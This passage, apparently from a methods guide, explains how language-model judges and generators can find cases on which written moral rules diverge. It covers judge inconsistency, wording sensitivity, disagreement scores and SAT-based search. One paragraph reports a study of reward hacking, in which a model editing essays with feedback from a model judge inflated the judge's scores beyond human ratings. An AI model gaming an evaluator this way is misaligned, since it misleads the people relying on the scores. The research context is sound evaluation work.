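They called a judge inconsistent on a scenario if this equation failed when the judge read each rule in a separate call. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. When the judge had to list its verdicts on all the rules in one call, its overall verdict almost always matched the list. So the models could combine their own verdicts correctly, and the inconsistencies came from how they read the individual rules.

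Part of the rise with the number of rules could be due to chance. If a judge wrongly answered "yes" to each rule just 1% of the time, independently, then 57 separate calls would produce at least one wrong "yes" on about 44% of scenarios that violate no rule. A high rate of inconsistency therefore does not show that the verdict on the whole set is wrong. The shifts for single rules are better evidence, because they compare average rates for the same rule in the two settings. But there was no agreed list of right answers, so a lenient verdict is not necessarily mistaken.

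Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Prompting. Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.
- Stating which rules outrank others. This helped Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, made Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5 worse, and left Olmo about the same.
- Training. They rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the whole set matched what its separate verdicts implied. Inconsistency on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules.
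- Rewriting the rules. One model revised the set to remove ambiguity while another looked for scenarios that were still ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios consistent, and made 4.0% inconsistent. Both revisions added explicit rankings and exemptions.

The training could just as well have made the single verdicts match the verdict on the whole set. Liao and colleagues say that developers should make this choice openly. One reason to read legal rules together is that courts try to interpret the parts of a statute as compatible.

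Rival rules are different because nobody intends them to apply together. Rules A, B and C are competing answers to one question. A judge given all three may try to make them compatible, which could remove the differences the search is meant to find. It might also exaggerate those differences because the prompt shows that the rules are being compared. Giving the judge one rule per call avoids both problems. Liao and colleagues also mention work by Pan and others, who found that when models checked responses against lists of criteria, separate calls gave better judgments than a single shared call.

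If a candidate is a list of principles, the judge can still apply them one at a time. Any principle that refers to others, such as "safety comes before honesty", has to be given to the judge together with those others. Comparing only two rules in separate calls takes two calls per case, so a shared call saves little.

### Changing the wording without changing the rule

A judge may react to a rule's phrasing even when it reads one rule at a time. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this by having a judge label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. They rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect the verdict: they changed the sentence structure, replaced words with equivalents ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the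 policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold of risk.

They also asked each judge the identical question three times at temperature zero, the least random setting. Without this comparison, ordinary variation in a judge's verdicts would look like sensitivity to wording.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ when the question is identical | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes when a strict policy becomes lenient |
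|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The extra changes were statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its usual instability. In one example, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge's verdict changed when an exception unrelated to the request moved to the front. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts.

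The judges seem able to distinguish real changes of policy from changes of wording at least partly, though Weng and colleagues conclude that they "cannot tell the two apart". Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", whereas equivalent rewrites had a much smaller effect. But even a small effect matters when searching for rare disagreements. If two rules truly disagree on 2% of cases and phrasing alone creates a 4% difference, the false disagreements can outnumber the real ones.

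The items on which rewrites changed the verdict hardly overlapped between any two judges. A second model family may therefore be more useful for catching this kind of error than for catching the shared mistakes described above.

You can measure both problems before the search by comparing rules that cannot disagree. First, you can enter one rule twice, as if it were two rivals. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the same question in 6.8% of comparisons, so with a judge like that, the two copies would appear to disagree on about 7% of cases. You can then compare two equivalent wordings, such as the "may break only if" and "must keep unless" versions of the rule about release. Any additional disagreement comes from the wording. Half of the cases Weng and colleagues took from their main collection were deliberately ambiguous, so a judge may be more consistent on your cases, which you can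 check with the first test.

If the false rate in these tests is higher than the rate at which your actual rules appear to diverge, the search has not yet found anything. It also helps to give rival rules the same sentence structure and put their exceptions in the same place, as in rules N and W.

### Letting the judge leave a question open

A judge model that must choose between "permitted" and "forbidden" will choose even when the rule gives no answer. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe how language models tend to settle on one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. They argue that this is harmful partly because it gives a borderline case a definite label, which hides the fact that the case was borderline.

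In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) ask two questions: "Does the policy permit this?" and "Does the policy prohibit this?" In their example, a school policy bans students from using AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The policy clearly does not prohibit this, but it doesn't exactly permit it either.

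| Does the rule permit it? | Does the rule prohibit it? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.5 |

The score is the average of the answer to the permission question and the reverse of the answer to the prohibition question. Two "no" answers therefore receive the same score as two "yes" answers, but they mean different things. Two "no" answers suggest that the rule does not settle the case. Two "yes" answers are a contradiction, so either the judge has made a mistake or the rule conflicts with itself. The original answers are worth keeping along with the score, and the contradictions are worth sending to a person.

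Dong and colleagues put both questions in one prompt. Separate calls would cost twice as much, but they would make contradictions easier to detect because the model could not adjust its second answer to fit its first.

An "unsure" option has a different purpose from "not settled by the rule". A judge can be certain that a rule doesn't settle a case. In other cases it may be unsure, either because it can't tell whether a broken wrist counts as "serious harm" or because it hasn't been told whether your friend released you from a promise. It is best to offer separate answers for a rule that doesn't settle the case, an unclear term and a missing fact, because each needs a different fix.

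With the assumed rates, suppose the judge answered "unsure" in half of the instances where it would otherwise have been wrong, and you dropped those cases. The share of real divergences would rise from 16% to about 28%. In practice the judge would also be unsure about some cases it would have got right, and many of those would be close to the line between the rules, so it is better to set the unsure cases aside than to delete them.

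### Three scores for disagreement

With two rules and firm verdicts, you only need to know whether the verdicts conflict. If there are more rules, several judges, or intermediate answers, a disagreement score helps you decide which cases to read first. Three scores are in use, and they can rank the same cases differently.

Zhang and colleagues use the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Models replied to each request, and a judge rated every reply from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), separately for the two values. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

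*D* = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

Using the larger standard deviation means that a conflict over either value is enough for a high score, though a rating error on either value can also raise the score. Zhang and colleagues kept cases with a score of at least 1.5, which guarantees that at least two replies differ by 3 points or more. The standard deviation grows with the distance between ratings, so replies rated 0 and 6 raise it much more than replies rated 2 and 4. With twelve replies, six at each end of the scale give the maximum of 3. But eleven at 0 and one at 6 give about 1.66, so a single extreme rating can be enough to put a case over the threshold.

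The DELTA score of Dong and colleagues starts from the mean verdict *m*, where 1 is "permitted", 0 is "forbidden" and 0.5 is undecided:

*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

If you treat each verdict as a probability of answering "permitted", then 2*m*(1 − *m*) is the chance that two answers drawn at random conflict. Doubling it makes the score run from 0 to 1. It separates exactly into two parts:

- indecision within raters, which is 4 times the average of *x*(1 − *x*) over the individual verdicts *x*;
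- difference between raters, which is 4 times the variance of the verdicts.

The four verdicts 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, for example, have a mean of 0.625, so their score is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375. Only the last verdict is undecided. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.0625 over the four verdicts, and four times that gives 0.25 for the indecision part. The variance of the verdicts is 0.171875, and four times that gives 0.6875 for the difference part. The two parts add up to 0.9375.

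Dong and colleagues designed this score to find ambiguous policies, and indecision is a sign of ambiguity. But the score can be misleading in a search for cases on which rules disagree. If four rival rules all fail to settle a case, every verdict is 0.5 and the score is 1, the highest possible, even though no rule contradicts another. The difference part of the score is 0 for such a case, so it is more useful for this search.

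Shannon entropy, which He and colleagues use, treats the verdicts as unordered categories. If *P*(*y*) is the fraction of verdicts in category *y*, the entropy is −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*), in bits. With two categories, this is the formula for the value of a question in query by committee. Entropy is higher when verdicts are spread more evenly over more categories, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the categories are, so a split between "permitted" and "not settled" counts as much as the same split between "permitted" and "forbidden".

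The table compares the scores on sets of four verdicts, where P is permitted (1), F is forbidden (0) and N is not settled (0.5). The standard deviation is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the verdicts and can be at most 0.5.

| Verdicts | Standard deviation | 4*m*(1 − *m*) | Indecision part | Difference part | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P P F F | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P P P F | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
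| P P F N | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| P P N N | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| N N N N | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy ranks P P F N highest, above the even split between permission and prohibition, because it contains three kinds of answer. The standard deviation and the difference part always give the same order on this scale, since the difference part is four times the variance. These two measures are the best suited to finding rules that contradict each other, while the indecision part will find gaps in the rules.

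### Disagreement between rules and between judges

These formulas work on verdicts from any source. When one judge applies several rules, disagreement among the verdicts reflects differences between the rules, but when several judges apply one rule, it means that the rule's wording is unclear or that some of the judges are wrong. If you put both kinds of verdicts into one list, you can't separate these causes using the score.

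Suppose three judges apply rules B and C to two cases, X and Y.

| Case | Verdicts on rule B | Verdicts on rule C | Score for all six verdicts | Part due to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | F F F | P P P | 1 | 1 |
| Y | F P F | P F P | 1 | 0.11 |

On case X every judge agrees about each rule, and the rules conflict. On case Y the judges disagree about both rules. Each case has three permissions and three prohibitions in its combined list of verdicts, so the DELTA score is 1 for both. Averaging the verdicts for each rule separates disagreement between rules from disagreement between judges. On case Y the averages are 1/3 for rule B and 2/3 for rule C. Their variance is 1/36, and four times that, about 0.11, is the part of the score that comes from the difference between the rules. The other 0.89 comes from judges who disagree about the same rule. Using the majority verdict for each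 rule would hide the judges' disagreement, because the majority verdicts are "forbidden" for B and "permitted" for C on both cases.

Judge models often disagree about a single rule. When He and colleagues gave five judges 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for its models, they found that for 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the scenarios. Any two of those rules could appear to conflict only because different judges had interpreted them.

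The purpose of a panel also affects what its disagreement means. Dong and colleagues gave their simulated raters opposing identities, such as a university administrator and a student activist, to learn how differently people might read a policy. A search for divergent cases needs judges who apply each rule as its author meant it, and invented identities would add disagreements unrelated to the rules.

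The cases to keep are therefore those like X, with high disagreement between the rules and little between the judges. Cases like Y belong in a separate file. Some will turn out to contain judging errors, and others will show that a word such as "serious" needs a definition. Once you define the word, the judges can read the case again, and the rules may turn out to disagree on it.

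## Asking a language model for cases that separate two written rules

Once you have tested the judge on cases with known verdicts, you can generate new cases. Rules A and B are good for practice because their wording shows what a case must contain to separate them. Rule A lets you break a promise only if the other person releases you, and rule B only if breaking it prevents serious harm. They disagree when exactly one of these conditions holds.

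| | Breaking the promise prevents serious harm | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The other person has released you | both permit | A permits, B forbids |
| The other person has not released you | A forbids, B permits | both forbid |

A language model can use three procedures to look for cases in the two cells where the rules disagree. It can write cases about promises in general, leaving the judge to pick out the ones that separate the rules. It can read both rules and write a case meant to separate them. Or it can try again after seeing the verdicts on its earlier cases. Each procedure takes more computation per case than the one before, but not necessarily more per divergent case, because a larger share of the cases may separate the rules.

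### Generating freely and filtering

The simplest prompt does not mention the rules. You ask for 1,000 short situations in which someone is thinking of breaking a promise. The judge applies rule A and rule B to each situation in separate calls, and you keep the situations where the two verdicts differ.

This would probably work quite well for A and B, since many stories about promises involve an emergency. But most of the conflicts would then be cases that B permits and A forbids. Stories in which the other person has already released the promiser are likely to be rarer, because they leave little to decide. Counting the conflicts in each direction separately is therefore useful, since a large total can include very few in one direction.

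The yield falls when the rules differ only in a detail. If two rules disagree on 2% of cases, finding each real divergence takes an average of 50 cases and 100 verdicts. Software testers have had much worse yields. Rao and colleagues ran a random generator of eBPF programs for about 12 hours. It produced 200,000 syntactically valid programs, and the eBPF implementations differed on four of them.

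Free generation is more efficient when there are many rules, because the same cases can be used for every pair. The generator also isn't shown the rules, so it can't tailor cases to make them conflict. The share of cases on which two rules conflict, corrected for judging errors, therefore roughly estimates how often they disagree on the situations this generator writes by default.

### Showing the generator both rules

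To find cases that separate two particular rules, you can put both in the prompt. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5 two versions of a policy and asked for three short fictional scenarios "that comply with the first version but violate the second". To request scenarios that comply with the second but violate the first, you swap their order. They point out that policies on the same topic usually have similar aims, so the model has to base the scenarios on details where the two versions differ.

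With rules A and B, the two requests might produce cases like these:

- Complies with A, violates B: you promised to drive your neighbour to the station. She tells you that she has found another lift and you needn't come, so you stay at home and read.
- Complies with B, violates A: you promised to return your neighbour's car by noon. At half past eleven your father has a stroke, and you use the car to take him to hospital. You cannot reach your neighbour.

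Results from software testing suggest that it helps to have the model list the differences before it writes tests. Rao and colleagues compared several prompts for eBPF, and every prompt below the first two rows of the table also included hand-written guidelines on what makes a test valid.

| What the model received | Tests that separated the implementations |
|---|---|
| The whole specification and three random example tests | 14 |
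| The relevant section and matching example tests | 39 |
| The requirements for each instruction | 38 |
| The same, with descriptions of the code | 29 |
| The same, with differences between those descriptions | 159 |
| The requirements, with differences found in the code itself | 200 |
| The requirements, with categories of past bugs | 271 |
| The requirements, with code differences and bug categories | 1,901 |

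Listing how the descriptions of the two implementations differed helped, but the descriptions alone did not. These figures are counts rather than success rates, and the richer prompts also produced more tests, because the model wrote tests for each difference on the list and, in the last row, for each combination of a difference and a bug category.

For moral rules, you can ask the model to list every way the two wordings might lead to different verdicts, and then ask for cases for each item. Rules A and B have two such differences (release and serious harm), and Rules N and W have three (distress, reputation and income). A list of situations that have caused trouble for similar rules, such as promises to the dead, could replace the bug categories.

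The guidelines are also worth copying, because they raised the share of valid tests from 24.8% to 66.3% in experiments by Rao and colleagues. Guidelines for promise cases might require the generator to name the action, state whether the other person has released you from the promise, and describe what would happen if you kept it.

Sometimes one of the two requests is impossible. Rule W forbids everything that rule N forbids, so no case complies with W and violates N. Dong and colleagues' published prompt does not let the model reply that no such case exists. It is better to allow that reply, because a model that has to produce something may misread one of the rules or write a case that doesn't fit. You can also use an impossible request to test the judge, since any case the judge records as permitted by W and forbidden by N must be a false divergence.

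The generator's own assessment that a case separates the two rules should not count as a verdict, because it may be wrong. Its prompt contains both rules, and Liao and colleagues found that judges often apply a rule differently when they read it together with others. The generator may also misunderstand a rule completely. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which describes a method of generating difficult training tasks for AI agents from written policies, gives an example. A model extracted the rule that a traveller's baggage must not exceed the free allowance, although the policy allowed extra bags for $50 each. A case about a traveller with one bag over the free allowance could be realistic and still not violate the policy.

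The judge therefore has to confirm both verdicts in separate calls. Asking the generator for a one-sentence reason for each intended verdict will help a person who later checks the case, but the judge should not see these reasons.

### Returning the results to the generator

If none of the cases separates the rules, you can tell the generator what went wrong and ask again. Etemadi and colleagues did this for programs with a tool called Mokav. It starts with two programs and an example input on which they give the same output, and then repeats these steps:

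1. The language model reads both programs, a description of each, the example input and its output. It also learns of any variable that took a value in one program that it never took in the other.
2. The model proposes ten new inputs.
3. Mokav runs both programs on these inputs and stops if their outputs differ on any of them.
4. Otherwise it takes the first of the ten inputs, reports that the outputs were the same, adds any new difference in the variables, and asks for another ten.

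In one example, the programs classify four stick lengths by whether three of them form a triangle. Both print "TRIANGLE" for the input 4 2 1 3. Mokav found the input 5 2 1 3, for which one prints "SEGMENT" and the other "SIGMENT". These outputs differ only because of a spelling mistake, and a case that separates two moral rules can be equally uninteresting.

Etemadi and colleagues tested Mokav on 1,535 pairs of programs from a coding competition. Each pair was a wrong answer and the same person's later correct one. With GPT-3.5, Mokav separated 58.9% of the pairs in the first round, 76.4% by the fourth and 81.7% by the tenth. A simpler method, which showed the model only one of the programs and asked for 100 inputs at once, separated 37.3%.

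The Mokav paper credits this improvement partly to the feedback, but its other experiments suggest that the extra attempts mattered more. Without the outputs and variable differences in its prompts, Mokav still succeeded on 79.4% of pairs. Five runs of the full system ranged from 80.1% to 81.7%, so the feedback may have added only a percentage point or two. In another version, the model proposed one input per round at temperature zero. After ten rounds it had separated 51.7% of the pairs, fewer than ten varied inputs had separated in the first round alone.

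Removing the example input as well reduced the success rate to 26.3%, mainly because the model could no longer identify what kind of input the programs accepted. An example probably matters less for moral cases, because they are written in ordinary prose, but it can still show the generator how long a case should be and which facts to include. Every version of Mokav failed to separate the same 11.5% of the pairs. Separating most of these required exact arithmetic, which the models of 2024 did badly.

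*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a different kind of feedback. It compares a program before and after a change and tells the model which of the changed lines its tests have not yet run. It found a difference in behaviour for 78.2% of 463 proposed changes. The equivalent for moral rules is a checklist of the clauses that differ. If every case so far for rules N and W concerns lost income, the next prompt can ask for a case about distress.

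*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) adapts Mokav's method as part of a system that writes programs. When two candidate programs have passed and failed exactly the same tests, the model is given the tests that both passed and writes a script to generate new inputs. If the programs' outputs differ on one of these inputs, the system saves a test for each output, although at least one of the tests must be wrong. You could similarly give the generator some cases on which A and B agree, such as the ordinary lunch, as examples of what to avoid.

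BACE solved 72.5% of 80 programming problems with the model GPT-OSS-120b, while the best competing system solved 67.5%. On the 37 hardest problems, it solved 49.6%, compared with 44.1% when the tests stayed fixed, but the three runs varied by more than that 5.5-point difference. These figures measure how often the system wrote a correct program, not how much the agreed tests helped it find differences.

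Suppose rule A forbids breaking a promise, rule B permits it to prevent serious harm, and you request a case where an act violates A but complies with B. The generator first writes that you promised to help a colleague move house, but your sister has a cold and wants you to bring her soup. The judge returns "forbidden" under both rules. You send the generator these verdicts and the judge's reason, which is that going without soup is not serious harm. In the generator's next case, your sister has a severe allergic reaction and needs you to drive her to hospital. Breaking the promise is still forbidden under A but is now permitted under B, so the loop stops.

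### What changes when a judge replaces program execution

Apart from crashes and random behaviour, running two programs on an input shows whether their outputs differ. A judge's verdicts can be wrong, and the loop stops at the first recorded conflict even if it is an error. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier, two rules that never disagree would appear to conflict on 9.5% of cases. The chance of at least one such false conflict in ten attempts is therefore 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63%, and it rises with further attempts.

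Repeating the verdicts removes only some of these errors. Hu and colleagues rerun every test and discard any whose result changes. This works for programs that behave unpredictably, but not for a judge that makes the same error each time.

The loop can also increase the error rate by steering the generator towards cases that the judge gets wrong. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a similar effect when one model repeatedly edited essays using feedback from a model judge. The judge and human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the edited ones much higher than people did. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and stronger when the editor and the judge shared the same context. A generator that keeps receiving "no serious harm" might make an illness slightly worse each time until the judge accepts the case.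 The loop would then stop near the threshold for serious harm, where the judge is least reliable.

You can reduce this risk by giving the judge only one rule and one case, without the earlier attempts. A model that took no part in the loop can then check the final case. You can also ask the generator to avoid borderline cases by making the release explicit and the harm plainly serious.

Silva and Perera faced the same difficulty, because a language model wrote the tests in their system and the tests could be wrong. A faulty test can favour a faulty program, and the program's success then makes the test look reliable. AgentCoder, an earlier system, treated its generated tests as correct. With GPT-OSS-120b, it solved 52.1% of the problems, while the model alone solved 57.5%. AgentCoder did improve GPT-5-Mini's results.

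BACE instead gives each test a probability *b* of being valid. When a program passes the test, the odds that the program is correct change by the factor

(*b* + α(1 − *b*)) / (β*b* + γ(1 − *b*))

Here α is the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, β is the chance that an incorrect program passes a valid test, and γ is the chance that an incorrect program passes an invalid one. For new tests, Silva and Perera set *b* = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.25. The factor is then 0.28/0.24, or about 1.17, before a further adjustment that can slow the updates. The one to three examples that come with each problem are known to be right, so *b* is practically 1 for them. Passing one of these examples multiplies the odds by 5, and failing one rules the program out.

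A moral search can also use trusted examples, which are cases with known verdicts. If you include a few in every round without marking them, you can reject any round in which the judge gets one wrong. This would show if the judge's reading of "serious harm" had changed, for instance after a model update, though it would not catch every error.

Even a well-run search will leave conflicts for people to read. *CornerCase* (2026), on testing implementations of network protocols, describes giving a language model the recorded differences in small batches. The model comments on each difference and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a real bug. Such a score can help people decide what to read first, but the model can also be wrong, so a low score is not a good reason to delete a case.

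### The DELTA study

Dong and colleagues measured how ambiguous each policy was by averaging its DELTA score over cases generated from pairs of policies. They also compared simulated raters with real people.

For each topic, the researchers drew 30 ordered pairs of policies at random, and GPT-5 wrote three cases per pair. They then randomly selected 60 of these 90 cases, or 40 for some topics. They did not filter for cases that complied with one policy and violated the other, so the study does not show how often the prompt produces such cases.

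One generated case proposes a change to the Sentencing Code that would discourage prison sentences of under 12 months, limit custody for technical breaches of probation to seven days, add probation staff and require quarterly reports to victims and courts. A rater who finds this proposal inconsistent with a policy could be objecting to any of these measures, so each case in a search should contain a single action to judge.

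GPT-5 also generated the raters, in pairs with opposing interests. Three calls produced ten raters each, and further prompts added four sentences to every description. The prompt did not mention a country, so one rater for a British debate about prisons was a homeowner in Michigan whose car had been stolen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered for each rater with its reasoning off, because reasoning tends to make the answers more alike. The main text describes a single prompt with both the permission and prohibition questions, but the appendix specifies separate queries.

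For the comparison with people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies on campus speech. Some were precise, such as a ban on true threats, and others were very vague, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real controversies, including one about a professor who displayed a "Thin Blue Line" flag on his office door. Thirty American adults judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats. The researchers told them to ignore their own opinions and apply the policy as written, like a referee.

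The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means that both put the policies in the same order and 0 means that the orders were unrelated. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 policies. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.76 for policies of this kind. The interval that Dong and colleagues report reflects only variation among human raters.

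In this comparison, both the people and the models judged real controversies, so it tested the simulated raters but not the generated cases. It is no evidence that the generated cases are realistic, or that people would disagree about them in the same way the simulated raters do.

Asking models directly how ambiguous each policy was, without cases or raters, matched the human results less well. Asking them to imagine cases and predict the disagreement did not help. To make the difference clearer, Dong and colleagues built an adversarial set of twenty policies based on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague but used a distinction that both groups of raters agreed on. The other ten sounded precise but contained a term that the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten policies that produced agreement as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put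 the policies in almost the reverse order.

The researchers designed both the policies and the raters to produce this pattern, and they do not claim that DELTA would work on a set designed to defeat it. The result still shows that how a rule sounds can be misleading, so asking a model whether two rules are likely to conflict cannot replace applying them to cases.

Dong and colleagues also tested how many cases and raters were needed. They scored policies from a Taiwanese debate about Uber using 60 generated cases and 30 simulated raters, then repeatedly recalculated the scores from smaller random selections. Fairly small selections gave rankings close to the full one. When they repeated the test on the campus policies with the real cases, ten cases and ten raters gave an average correlation of 0.87 with the full ranking.

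As they point out, this shows only that the rankings are stable within the existing pool. Every selection came from the same 60 cases, so none could include a kind of situation missing from that pool. In a search for divergent cases, stable results are a reason to stop drawing from one prompt, but they don't show that no other such cases exist.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity helps people agree. They examined the Uber debate and three Austrian debates about climate policy, in which participants voted on one another's proposals and fell into two opposing groups. More ambiguous proposals did not reliably win broader support from both groups in any of the four debates, and in the debate on energy they tended to win less. A British experiment with AI-written group statements gave a similar result. Among groups that began divided, more ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly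 agree" ratings and more mild or neutral ones, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

These results give you little reason to leave a candidate rule vague in the hope that more people will accept it. But they are only correlations, and nobody compared the ambiguity scores in these debates with human judgments. Dong and colleagues also warn that generating cases from pairs of policies may miss ambiguities that appear only when several interact, or in situations that no policy author would anticipate.

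### Choosing a procedure

Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and making one request in each direction for every pair takes 380 requests. The table compares how many model calls the three procedures need, assuming one verdict per rule and case.

| Procedure | Cases | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation, with every rule applied to every case | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Three cases per request, judged under the two rules in the pair | 1,140 | 2,280 |
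| A loop of up to ten rounds per request, with one case per round | up to 3,800 | up to 7,600 |

It makes sense to start with requests for specific pairs, because they take the least work in this example and should usually have a higher yield than free generation. Applying all twenty rules to every resulting case would raise the number of verdicts to 22,800. Doing so may be worthwhile for just the cases you keep, since a case written for one pair often separates others too.

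If a request produces no valid conflict, you can ask for ten varied cases before building a loop, because the Mokav results suggest that most of the benefit comes from extra attempts. The loop is best kept for pairs of rules that still appear to agree but whose wording clearly differs. It needs a fixed limit on rounds and a trial on two equivalent rules to see how often it reports a false conflict.

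A small pool of cases generated without asking for conflicts is useful for comparison, because someone who asks only for conflicts will find plenty of them, even between rules that agree on nearly every case people actually face. Real disputes make a better comparison, if you can find enough of them, because nobody invented them to separate your rules.

Cases are likely to become more artificial as you push the model harder to find them. A loop that has failed eight times may succeed on the ninth with a promise involving identical twins and a faulty telephone. The rules may disagree about such a case, but people's verdicts on it might depend more on the odd details than on their views about promises. Recording which procedure and round produced each case helps to detect this problem. If people's answers favour one rule in the early cases and another in the late ones, someone should reread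 the late cases before counting them as evidence.

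## Computing the divergent cases from formal versions of the rules

To write a divergent case, a language model must both find a combination of facts on which the rules disagree and write a story in which those facts hold. If each rule is translated into a logical formula, a program can do the first task by computing every combination of facts on which the formulas give different verdicts. The language model then writes only the stories.

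### The promise rules as formulas

Three yes-or-no facts are enough for rules A, B and C:

- R: the other person has released you from the promise.
- H: breaking the promise prevents serious harm.
- G: breaking the promise does more good than keeping it.

Rule A permits breaking the promise if R is true, rule B if H is true, and rule C if G is true. Otherwise, each rule forbids it. Each of the three facts can be true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations.

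| R | H | G | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Hand-made case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | permitted | permitted | permitted | – |
| yes | yes | no | permitted | permitted | forbidden | – |
| yes | no | yes | permitted | forbidden | permitted | – |
| yes | no | no | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | 4 (release, slight loss) |
| no | yes | yes | forbidden | permitted | permitted | 2 (injured stranger) |
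| no | yes | no | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | – |
| no | no | yes | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | 3 (promise to the dead man) |
| no | no | no | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | 1 (ordinary lunch) |

In two of these rows, breaking the promise prevents serious harm but does not do more good. If we assume that H implies G, we can remove those rows. The rules disagree on four of the remaining six.

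Three of the four cases were already on the hand-made list. In the fourth, the other person has released you from the promise, no serious harm is at stake, and breaking the promise does more good. Only rule B forbids breaking it. For example, your friend tells you that you need not come to lunch because she would rather sleep, and you are glad of the free hour. This is about the most ordinary way for a promise to end. The case also separates B from C, which previously only the promise to the dead man could do.

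Assuming that H implies G excludes some cases on which the rules disagree. Suppose you promised to drive two badly injured people to hospital, but could instead drive a third person who is just as badly hurt. Breaking the promise prevents serious harm to one person and leaves two without help. Rule B permits this as worded, while rule C forbids it. The search can never return this case under that assumption. If you drop the assumption, the search will also return combinations that may be hard to turn into a sensible story.

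A stronger assumption would remove even more cases. Suppose H and G always had the same value, so that breaking a promise did more good exactly when it prevented serious harm. Rules B and C disagree only when H and G differ, so they would be extensionally equivalent, agreeing on every case the assumption allows. A translator could introduce this assumption by accident, by using one symbol for both "prevents serious harm" and "does more good".

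A rule that leaves some cases open needs two formulas, one for when it permits an action and one for when it forbids the action. To find direct conflicts between two rules, you look for cases where one rule's permission formula and the other's prohibition formula are both true.

### Letting a solver do the search

Eight rows fit on a page, but each extra fact doubles the number of rows, so thirty facts need more than a billion. A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To compare B and C, you give it the formula "H and G differ, and H implies G". It returns H false and G true. You then add a formula that rules out this result and run the solver again. It finds no other values, so the list of divergent cases is complete.

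Unlike a long run of agreements between judged cases, this proves that no other combination of these facts separates the rules.

B and C disagree here whether or not your friend has released you (R), so the generator can choose freely whether the story contains a release. Logicians call a minimal set of facts like "not H, and G" a *prime implicant* of the disagreement. Once you fix both facts, the rules disagree whatever else is true, but if you leave either open, the rules may agree.

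A solver also uses only the premises it is given. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares two ways of deciding whether one legal text implies another. Language models working alone often found an implication where the text left the question open. When the solver Z3 worked from the models' translations, it was more likely to return "insufficient information". This would prevent a mistake like assuming that the dead man "would not have minded". But the solver can also return that result wrongly, because the translation omitted a relevant premise.

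### Nine translations of ten legal provisions

The fullest test of this method so far comes from law. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models translate ten provisions of European Union law into logic. Each translation is a tree whose root is the legal consequence, such as "this practice is prohibited", and whose branches break it down into smaller conditions joined by "and" or "or", sometimes with a negation. Vernie and Grabmair then compared the decisions that each pair of translations of the same provision would produce, 360 pairs in all.

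The models had chosen their own concepts, so Vernie and Grabmair first needed a shared vocabulary. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to group conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. It was the only one of three candidate models to give consistent groupings when they repeated the task, but they found that it had missed some matches. For each pair of trees, they used the most detailed conditions that both trees shared as the yes-or-no facts.

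Pairs of trees that shared very little usually came out as equivalent because there was nothing left to compare. Vernie and Grabmair therefore kept only the 304 pairs in which the comparison covered enough of both trees. In about half of these pairs, the trees disagreed on at least one combination of facts.

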